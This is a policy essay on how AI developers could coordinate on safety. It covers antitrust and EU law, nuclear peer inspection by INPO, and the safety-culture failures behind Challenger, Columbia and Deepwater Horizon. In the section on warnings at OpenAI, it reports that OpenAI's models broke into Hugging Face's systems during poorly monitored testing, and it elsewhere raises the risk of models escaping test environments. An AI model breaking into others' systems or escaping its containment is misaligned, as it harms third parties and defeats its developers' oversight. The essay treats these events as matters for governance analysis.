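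Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate suggests, through options that differ in protection and oversight. His argument is persuasive for tests and incident reports, but much less so for a binding pause.

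### Guidance or exemption

Most antitrust experts would prefer guidance to an exemption, judging by *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The most common answer was that the rule of reason can handle genuine safety cooperation, but that companies would benefit from advice, including prompt business review letters. One expert said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted binding regulation instead of an exemption, arguing that the developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first.

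The experts disagreed about how much safety coordination existing law can allow. One objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and the agencies are not trained to do it. That expert still preferred guidance to legislation, because officials can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. At least one expert was willing to consider exempting explicit coordination, fearing that companies would otherwise gradually weaken the rules.

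The agencies had asked the public in February whether to replace their withdrawn guidelines. A former general counsel of the FTC, writing for the Mercatus Center, called the inquiry "timely and welcome". In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead had urged the agencies to announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. By August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and in November the experts were still asking for some.

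Government guidance could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because a statement of the government's intentions does not stop customers from suing. An exemption could defeat such a suit, but it would also remove a check on the companies when officials are reluctant to enforce the law. Congress could instead follow its 1984 approach and limit damages for safety agreements that companies report to the government, including quick exchanges without a formal contract. Customers could still recover their losses, but an engineer's mistake would no longer expose a company to triple damages.

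Congress had not enacted an antitrust exemption by early December 2026. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and Congress was still working on it in December.

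### European rules

The European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it gives companies more ways to justify one. Under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
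- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

Even a joint delay could pass this test in principle, whereas an American court that classed it as a naked restraint would not consider any such justification. The companies would have to prove all four points, and the third would be hard to prove if each company could have tested its own models for longer.

The EU has a safe harbour for joint research between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The leading AI developers might well exceed that together, and would then have to justify their agreement on its own merits. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission treats sustainability standards favourably if they are open and voluntary and leave any company free to exceed them. It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability, but the Commission used similar reasoning when it told the diesel carmakers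 which of their joint projects were acceptable.

European judges have also been more willing to consider aims other than competition. In 2002 the EU's highest court accepted a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. The American engineers lost with a similar argument. In 2023 the court made clear that this reasoning doesn't justify agreements whose object is to restrict competition, so it probably wouldn't justify a bare promise to stop releasing models.

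The European Commission can fine a company that breaks EU competition law up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, though the company doesn't pay triple damages. The Schiff–Banks bill wouldn't protect developers there because it covers only American law. Developers that sell the same model in both markets would need any joint delay to comply with both European and American law.

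## Safety culture and oversight by peers

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a delay, but it leaves them much freer to inspect each other. American nuclear utilities have inspected each other since shortly after the country's worst reactor accident, in 1979. Their system is the best-known case of peer oversight, in which firms in one industry inspect and pressure each other, usually through a common body. The inspectors check equipment and paperwork, but they also try to judge a plant's safety culture, which is much harder to see.

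### Recognising a safety culture

The term "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Operators there had switched off safety systems to finish a delayed test, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed a poor safety culture. In 1992 the advisers shifted more of the blame to the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. Engineers had noticed a dangerous flaw in the control rods at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood it. A poor safety culture therefore includes failing to pass on warnings as well as carelessness by workers.

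The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how careful people come to accept a known fault. She studied the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some on earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage, decided the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved the next launch. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, she thought "structural secrecy" made it worse, because the layers of a large organisation kept people from telling each other what they knew.

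A run of successes is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. In 1989 a research office of Congress calculated that if 98 percent of Shuttle flights succeeded, NASA had an even chance of losing another Shuttle within 34 flights. NASA would be just as likely to complete all 34 without a loss, and its managers would then feel very confident even though the Shuttle was as dangerous as before.

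Counts of small accidents can mislead too. The oil company BP reported in 2009 that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. But an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, and in April 2010 a blowout killed 11 people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reports that investigators of the refinery explosion found BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting how often its chatbot gives harmful answers without checking whether a model can get out of its test environment.

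Asking the staff works better, if someone reads the answers carefully. Reviewers surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the blowout and found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. But 46 percent of the crew surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Another sign of a healthy organisation is that, when people disagree about whether to launch, those who want to launch have to prove that it is safe. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA instead made a contractor prove that it was unsafe to fly, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

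### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". Two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit they fund themselves.

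According to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of how the nuclear industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had previously behaved like an "independent barony". After the accident, utilities realised that the worst operator among them could ruin all the others, hence the book's title. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" because it depends on what members of a profession expect from each other. Gunningham and Rees later argued that economists had largely overlooked this kind of control because they study individuals more than groups.

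INPO inspects every American nuclear plant about once every two years. In 2010 there were 66 sites with 104 reactors, owned by 26 utilities. A team usually has about 20 people. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site and another week or two on their report. They also watch the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because a plant can meet every item on one and still be badly run.

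INPO's work is cheap by the nuclear industry's standards. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. It pays its staff about what utilities pay, which a government agency can seldom do.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects plants too, but it long believed that it should regulate "power plants not people", according to the American Nuclear Society. Officials worried that a utility would feel less responsible for safety if the government interfered with its management. An INPO inspector who has run a control room can presumably tell a manager that the staff are complacent without weakening the utility's sense of responsibility.

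### Grades for chief executives

INPO grades each plant after an inspection. Once a year, usually in November, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade.

| Grade | Share of plants around 2010 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | About 40% | Congratulations in front of the whole conference |
| 2 | 40–50% | No announcement outside the room |
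| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | Closer attention from INPO; for a 4, the chief executive must explain the grade on the spot |
| 5 (worst) | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

One chief executive told investigators that the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies may then lend that utility experienced staff. If a utility ignores INPO's criticism, INPO can complain to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. Up to 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

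Suspension would be serious because it could put a utility's insurance at risk. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office, though they don't get copies, and they charge less to insure plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight from someone else, and would probably lose its coverage. As of 2011, none had tried.

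Federal law also makes the utilities financially responsible for each other. If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance can pay, the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute. Reddy, a commentator on AI insurance, argues that this gives each operator a strong incentive to watch the others.

The public doesn't see the grades. INPO encourages plants to show their reports to the NRC, and it must make sure that utilities report any defect the law requires them to. But members try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits, and people who live near a plant with a grade of 4 may never find out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Secrecy probably makes managers more candid, as it does for airlines that share reports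 of near misses, but it also means that outsiders have little way to check how strict INPO is.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO arranged more inspections, met with managers from the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent letters, but was not satisfied with the response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

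The National Commission treats this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout". That is fair, since INPO found the problem early and later helped to force out the people responsible. But it needed the NRC to order the shutdown, which came more than two years after the first report.

At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, both INPO and the NRC failed. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years and came to treat them as routine, much as NASA had treated the damaged seals. Visits by INPO's teams had not prevented this. The NRC had wanted plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep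 running until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the owner's finances had strongly influenced that decision.

INPO now describes Davis-Besse as a "defining moment". It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, to assess its own respect for safety regularly, and to investigate any unexplained abnormal reading. In 2004 the industry adopted eight principles of safety culture, including "a questioning attitude", and INPO's inspectors began to judge plants against them the next year. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years by then, so experienced inspectors can evidently miss a slow decline when nothing dramatic happens.

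### How much of the improvement came from INPO

Nuclear plants became more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant was above 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' exposure to radiation and their rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

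It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' staff "the bulk of the credit" in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Both measure everyday reliability, which probably goes with a lower risk of disaster, but Davis-Besse ran for years with a hidden and very dangerous fault.

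After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies started Responsible Care, a voluntary code of conduct without INPO's inspections and penalties. Some research credits it with creating pressure among executives at industry meetings. But Andrew King of Dartmouth found that the code neither led its members to improve their performance nor attracted more responsible firms, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. It did help their shares, because an accident at one chemical company pulled down the share prices of others much less than before the programme. If a programme shields companies from each other's accidents without making accidents less likely, it weakens their reason to watch each other.

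Electric utilities' handling of coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, is an even closer comparison. Utilities opposed government rules on the ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear reactors and is a member of INPO. The same owner could thus be subject to demanding peer inspections at its nuclear plants and only a weak voluntary plan at its coal plants. A single accident doesn't prove that the difference in oversight caused it, but it suggests that utilities aren't unusually careful by nature.

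### Columbia and United Space Alliance

United Space Alliance also brought two rivals together with government backing, but it gave them no way to inspect each other. Rockwell and Lockheed Martin formed the joint venture in 1995, and in 1996 NASA gave it a single contract for most of the Space Shuttle's daily operations. Boeing soon bought Rockwell's share.

The Shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before 2003, partly because NASA used Shuttle money to cover overruns on the International Space Station. As NASA tried to save money, the number of people working on the Shuttle fell from about 30,100 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. The contractors' workforce shrank by 40 percent, but NASA's own shrank by 55 percent, which left fewer officials to check the contractors' work. NASA also outsourced some of the safety oversight. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency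 from 1992 to 2001, called the claim that budget cuts would affect safety "a bunch of crap". He followed a school of management that considered separate checks unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the Space Shuttle Columbia during launch. Shuttles had landed safely after earlier foam strikes, so managers had come to see them as a maintenance problem. Engineers from NASA and its contractors wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the damage was dangerous, but the engineers could hardly show that without the pictures. On 1 February, Columbia broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

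NASA's managers were also in a hurry. They had set a date in February 2004 for launching the last major American section of the space station, and each delayed Shuttle flight put that date at risk. SpaceRef calls the date arbitrary and mentions a screen saver that NASA distributed to keep staff focused on meeting it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". After Challenger, NASA had reformed its management and created a safety office at its headquarters, but it never gave the office the direct authority over safety at the space centres that investigators had recommended. By 2003, schedule pressure had returned and safety staff were again not speaking up.

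NASA's managers made the decisions about Columbia's wing, and the foam came from a fuel tank that Lockheed Martin built under a different contract, so none of this shows that United Space Alliance was careless. But NASA later reduced the venture's fee for the period of the accident, as the venture itself had proposed, because it was "an integral member of the Shuttle management team". That integration was the problem with the arrangement. NASA was the customer, the manager and the inspector at once, and it had no second operator to compare with United Space Alliance. INPO, by contrast, could tell a utility that 25 others did something better. A government department that depends on one AI developer's models for its own work could easily end up in NASA's position.

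### An offshore version of INPO

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO. The case for it looked strong. Deepwater drilling, like running a reactor, is complicated, and accidents are rare but catastrophic. When BP's well blew out, the whole industry suffered. The oil and gas under the sea also belong to the American public, so the government could have made joining a condition of drilling.

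The National Commission also saw obstacles. INPO inspects fixed plants with a few well-known designs, but drilling rigs move and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies feared that visiting inspectors would learn their trade secrets, and they wanted assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. Responsibility on a rig is also more divided, so a body that inspected only the oil companies would have missed much of what went wrong at BP's well. BP was in charge of the well, but nine of the 11 men who died worked for Transocean, which ran the rig. The cement that Halliburton, another contractor, had prepared for the well repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

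One recommendation was that the new institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, which had long opposed stricter safety rules. But in 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the American Petroleum Institute.

In creating the Center for Offshore Safety, the oil industry copied the parts of INPO that help a willing company improve, but left out most of what made INPO hard for companies to ignore. The Center sets standards for auditors, collects data on incidents and spreads good practice. Since 2010 the government has required offshore operators to have a safety management system, but it did not make membership in the Center a condition for drilling. Insurance also puts less pressure on oil companies than on nuclear operators, since a company like BP can largely insure itself.

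### The warnings at OpenAI

The best evidence so far on safety culture at an AI developer is unflattering. In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported on emails written months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the start of the article. Two employees had told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

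Much as at NASA, people with relevant knowledge raised a concern, and managers responded by citing a scheduled date. According to Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, employees also said that the company's president and its head of information security made many of the daily security decisions, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. By contrast, the chief executive of a nuclear utility has to answer in person for a bad grade.

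OpenAI replied that it takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but that it needs to improve faster. It also slowed some of its development work. Other developers, including Google, have disclosed similar incidents. Outsiders can't tell how many other warnings OpenAI's executives acted on, and a warning looks more important after an accident. Still, the emails are stronger evidence than a policy document, because they record what executives did when addressing safety concerns would have caused delays.

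In October OpenAI dismissed members of its safety team who had worked on the investigation of the incident. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), three former employees published a letter answering allegations about why they were dismissed, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know the reasons. Fear of reprisals was one of the few warning signs that the survey on the Deepwater Horizon picked up.

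### Whether AI developers could oversee each other

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry groups can apply AI companies' own expertise to safety. The record of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) suggests that this works only if an accident at one company hurts the others, inspectors know the work, bad inspection results have consequences, and a regulator can step in.

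**Shared loss.** An accident at one AI developer already harms the others to some extent. Duball describes the Hugging Face break-in as the event that set off the latest push for safety, which led to the September accord. But rivals can also gain from an accident. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers waiting for it could turn to Anthropic or Google. By contrast, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so no German operator gained from having a better safety record than the others. A government could bring AI closer to the nuclear case by making developers share the cost of a very large accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators.

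**Expert inspectors.** The people who best understand how a frontier model can go wrong mostly work for frontier developers. Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to using them as inspectors than money. An inspectorate like INPO, whose whole budget is $99 million, would be a small expense for the companies that signed the September accord, even at AI researchers' salaries. INPO's members don't share their costs or their plans for selling power, but inspectors can judge a reactor without that information. An AI developer's training methods, however, are both a trade secret and a possible source of danger. Without seeing those methods, inspectors from rival companies could still examine matters such as how a developer isolates models during tests, who watches the logs, and who can stop a test, which the two OpenAI employees wrote about.

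A visit every two years would be far too rare, because a developer may release several new models in that time. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors stationed at each company more or less permanently, and they might then become too friendly with its staff. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk but make trade secrets more likely to leak.

The board committees the accord calls for could be useful, since INPO also takes its complaints to the board when a chief executive won't listen. But each committee will hear only about its own company, so its members won't know whether a mediocre report is normal or alarming. The chief executives could follow INPO's method by having an independent body read out each company's grade at the regular meetings they have already agreed to hold. Each company's internal safety team also needs the authority to stop a test or a release, which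 NASA's safety office lacked. Without it, the team can do little more than the two employees did.

Insurers have no comparable influence over AI developers. No insurer is known to require frontier developers to accept peer inspections, and the largest developers could probably manage without insurance. Customers might put pressure on developers instead, since they can switch developers far more easily than a household could switch nuclear utilities. This is a reason to publish AI developers' inspection grades, although companies would then dispute each grade more strongly and might tell inspectors less.

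Peer oversight depends on a credible regulator, and this is where AI falls furthest short. Government evaluators can test a model, but no federal agency has licensing power over developers like the NRC's or routine authority to shut down an unsafe project. INPO complained about Peach Bottom for more than two years before the NRC acted, whereas the OpenAI emails came only months before the break-in. A peer body with no regulator behind it would probably have sent OpenAI a letter of complaint, and the tests could have gone ahead.

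### Nuclear utilities did not compete for customers

One objection to any comparison with INPO is that its founders were not really rivals. In 1979, households could buy electricity only from their local utility. State officials set prices that covered a utility's approved costs, so the utility could usually recover what it spent on safety. It also lost no customers by sharing good ideas with utilities elsewhere. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers and try to release them first.

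The sale of US nuclear reactors is a partial test of whether market pressure weakens safety. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all seemed to fall at the plants that had been sold, even though other economists found that the sales raised output by about ten percentage points.

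The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. The estimated effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, competition did not make the plants measurably less safe. INPO also survived the change, and its members kept sharing safety lessons after some of them began to compete.

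So competition alone doesn't make peer oversight impossible, but power companies compete in an unusually mild way. One plant's electricity is the same as another's, a nuclear plant can normally sell all it produces, and no company wins the market by generating first. Safety also pays for itself most of the time. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, a reactor that went from six shutdowns a year to none would save $60 million, about sixty times its share of INPO's budget.

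AI developers have some of the same incentive, because customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. The incentive fails when safety requires waiting. The owner of Davis-Besse had a strong interest in avoiding a ruined reactor, but asked to postpone an inspection that would have interrupted production. AI developers face that choice before every release, and they have more to lose by waiting if a rival may release a better model in the meantime. Hausman also stresses that the nuclear result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster, because the law limits its liability.

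Nuclear power now has companies that look more like AI developers. Dozens of firms, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. The Energy Department wanted the first reactors in its pilot programme running by 4 July 2026. As of April, only one of the nine companies in that programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Some said they might join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

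The NRC plans fewer inspections at existing plants, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true of the older utilities, which spent decades under both bodies, but it is a poor reason to expect the same of newcomers that are in a hurry and have not agreed to INPO's oversight.

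## What official endorsement tells the public

Hardly anyone who buys an AI model can inspect the company that made it, so many buyers will go by what officials seem to think of that company. A hospital manager who saw six technology companies sign a safety accord with the President in September 2026 could reasonably suppose that somebody in the government had looked into them first. To get from "the government endorses this developer" to "this developer is safe", the manager needs four premises:

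1. The government checked something that bears on safety.
2. The people who did the checking were independent, both of the developer and of anyone else who wanted a particular answer.
3. A developer that failed would have lost the endorsement or never received it.
4. Outsiders can see the result.

A good check is still good if its result is secret, but outsiders then have to take its relevance, independence and strictness on trust.

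The fewer careless developers officials endorse, the more the public learns from an endorsement. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and that officials endorse 95 percent of those. If officials also endorse 90 percent of the careless ones, an endorsed developer has a 51 percent chance of being careful, barely above the 50 percent chance for any developer. If they endorse only 20 percent of the careless ones, the chance rises to 83 percent.

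### What officials check

The September accord is a set of promises about future conduct, so it certifies nothing about how the companies behaved before they signed.

In the review under Executive Order 14409, officials test powerful models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The NSA labels a model "covered" when it finds the model unusually good at this, so the label is closer to a warning than a compliment. A buyer can't learn from it whether the developer watches its models during training or listens to its safety staff. In June the White House discouraged a broader reading, stating that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). The review could improve cybersecurity, as intended, without making any developer more careful.

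CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, comes closer to what a buyer would want, because it evaluates models' security as well as their capabilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the center's work with federal crash tests. The government crashes cars, measures the damage and publishes the data, so buyers can look up how a car performed on the risk that worries them. Buyers of AI could do something similar for a few models until June 2026, when the center stopped publishing its findings.

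### How well companies kept the promises of 2023

The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 are old enough to show what happens to an endorsed company that falls short. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to share information about risks and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits.

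*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

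The average score was 53.3 percent. These are the results for the best-known companies:

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Signed the September 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Yes |
| Apple (lowest of the 16) | 13.3% | No |
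| xAI | Did not sign | Yes, through SpaceX |

The companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, which a thief could use to run the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits the individual companies' scores.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Apple also had less than six months between signing and the cut-off date. Other scores are too high. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 percent, largely because companies that made no such models got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it.

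A company's total score can hide a weakness that later proves important. OpenAI scored highest overall but got no point for empowering its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection got that point. In 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's executives had put a release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models.

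Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, averaged 74.4 percent for keeping their promises, against 40.7 percent for everyone else. Membership itself earned one of the 30 points, because it counted as a way of sharing information about risks, but that explains only about a tenth of the gap. The rest is most likely because the members are the largest developers, which had the most to report and the most staff to write it up. Outsiders such as Palantir and Salesforce had also signed promises that fitted their business poorly. The Forum may also have helped its members keep their promises, since it has published technical reports partly for that purpose.

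A company could not easily have lost its endorsement over any of this, because the White House never set up a way to monitor compliance. Apple, which scored 4 points out of 30, had the same signatory status as OpenAI, which scored 25. A mediocre record did not keep companies out of the next accord either, as Nvidia's case shows. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its score may be unfair, and a different president chose the companies in 2026. Even so, a buyer would have been wrong to take the second endorsement as a sign that a company had kept its earlier promises.

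Companies can also lose official favour without failing any safety check, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found the government's actions against the company "illegal and baseless". A month later Anthropic signed the accord. A hospital that followed the government by dropping Anthropic's models in the spring and buying them again in the autumn would have learned nothing about their safety.

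Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, listing what they had done about each one. For the signatories of the September accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. As of November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them.

### What transparency scores can add

Independent scorecards partly make up for the missing monitoring. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking from which Wang and colleagues took much of their method. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it.

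A transparency score measures how much a developer discloses rather than how safe its models are. A developer that publishes alarming test results in full deserves a high score, while one that publishes nothing gets a low score even if its models behave perfectly. Companies also control much of what the scorers see. The score is therefore an indirect guide to safety. Buyers can use it mainly to judge how far anyone could check a company's other claims, so an official endorsement of a company with a low score deserves less weight.

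Scorers struggle to see inside a company, however many indicators they use. Government evaluators can see much more, because developers give them models that nobody else has. Whether the public benefits depends on what officials are willing to publish.

### The framework that nobody published

The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models by its deadline of 1 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later officials went through the final version with a larger group of invited companies. Companies that weren't invited didn't know what it said. These were generally smaller and open-source developers, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

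Officials at first gave little explanation for withholding the framework from the public. Trump's order classified the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House didn't respond when asked for its reasons. Officials had also told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. That endorsement would have told the public that a review existed, but not what it required.

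Secrecy also undermines a voluntary programme because companies that don't know what the review involves may not volunteer for it, as people in the industry told Semafor. Companies that attended the briefing still had questions five weeks later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that sources didn't know how to approach the government or who would review the models.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, which know the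 rules.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework on 1 September, after requesting it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The two sides then agreed on what Protect Democracy was looking for.

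On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list of 30 records, 60 pages in all:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal advice and deliberation |
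| Draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | Internal advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have a model early | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

Some of these grounds look stronger than others. The lists of trusted partners came from the developers' own customer lists, which companies normally keep from their rivals. The case for treating the framework as internal deliberation seems weaker, since it is the finished policy and companies are expected to follow it. The appeal to national security is also awkward, because that exemption protects classified information, yet in August an official had defended the secrecy by talking about unclassified information. Perhaps someone classified the framework later, or the official spoke imprecisely.

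Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November. By early December, there was still no report that the White House had published the framework.

### Whether the review works as a licence

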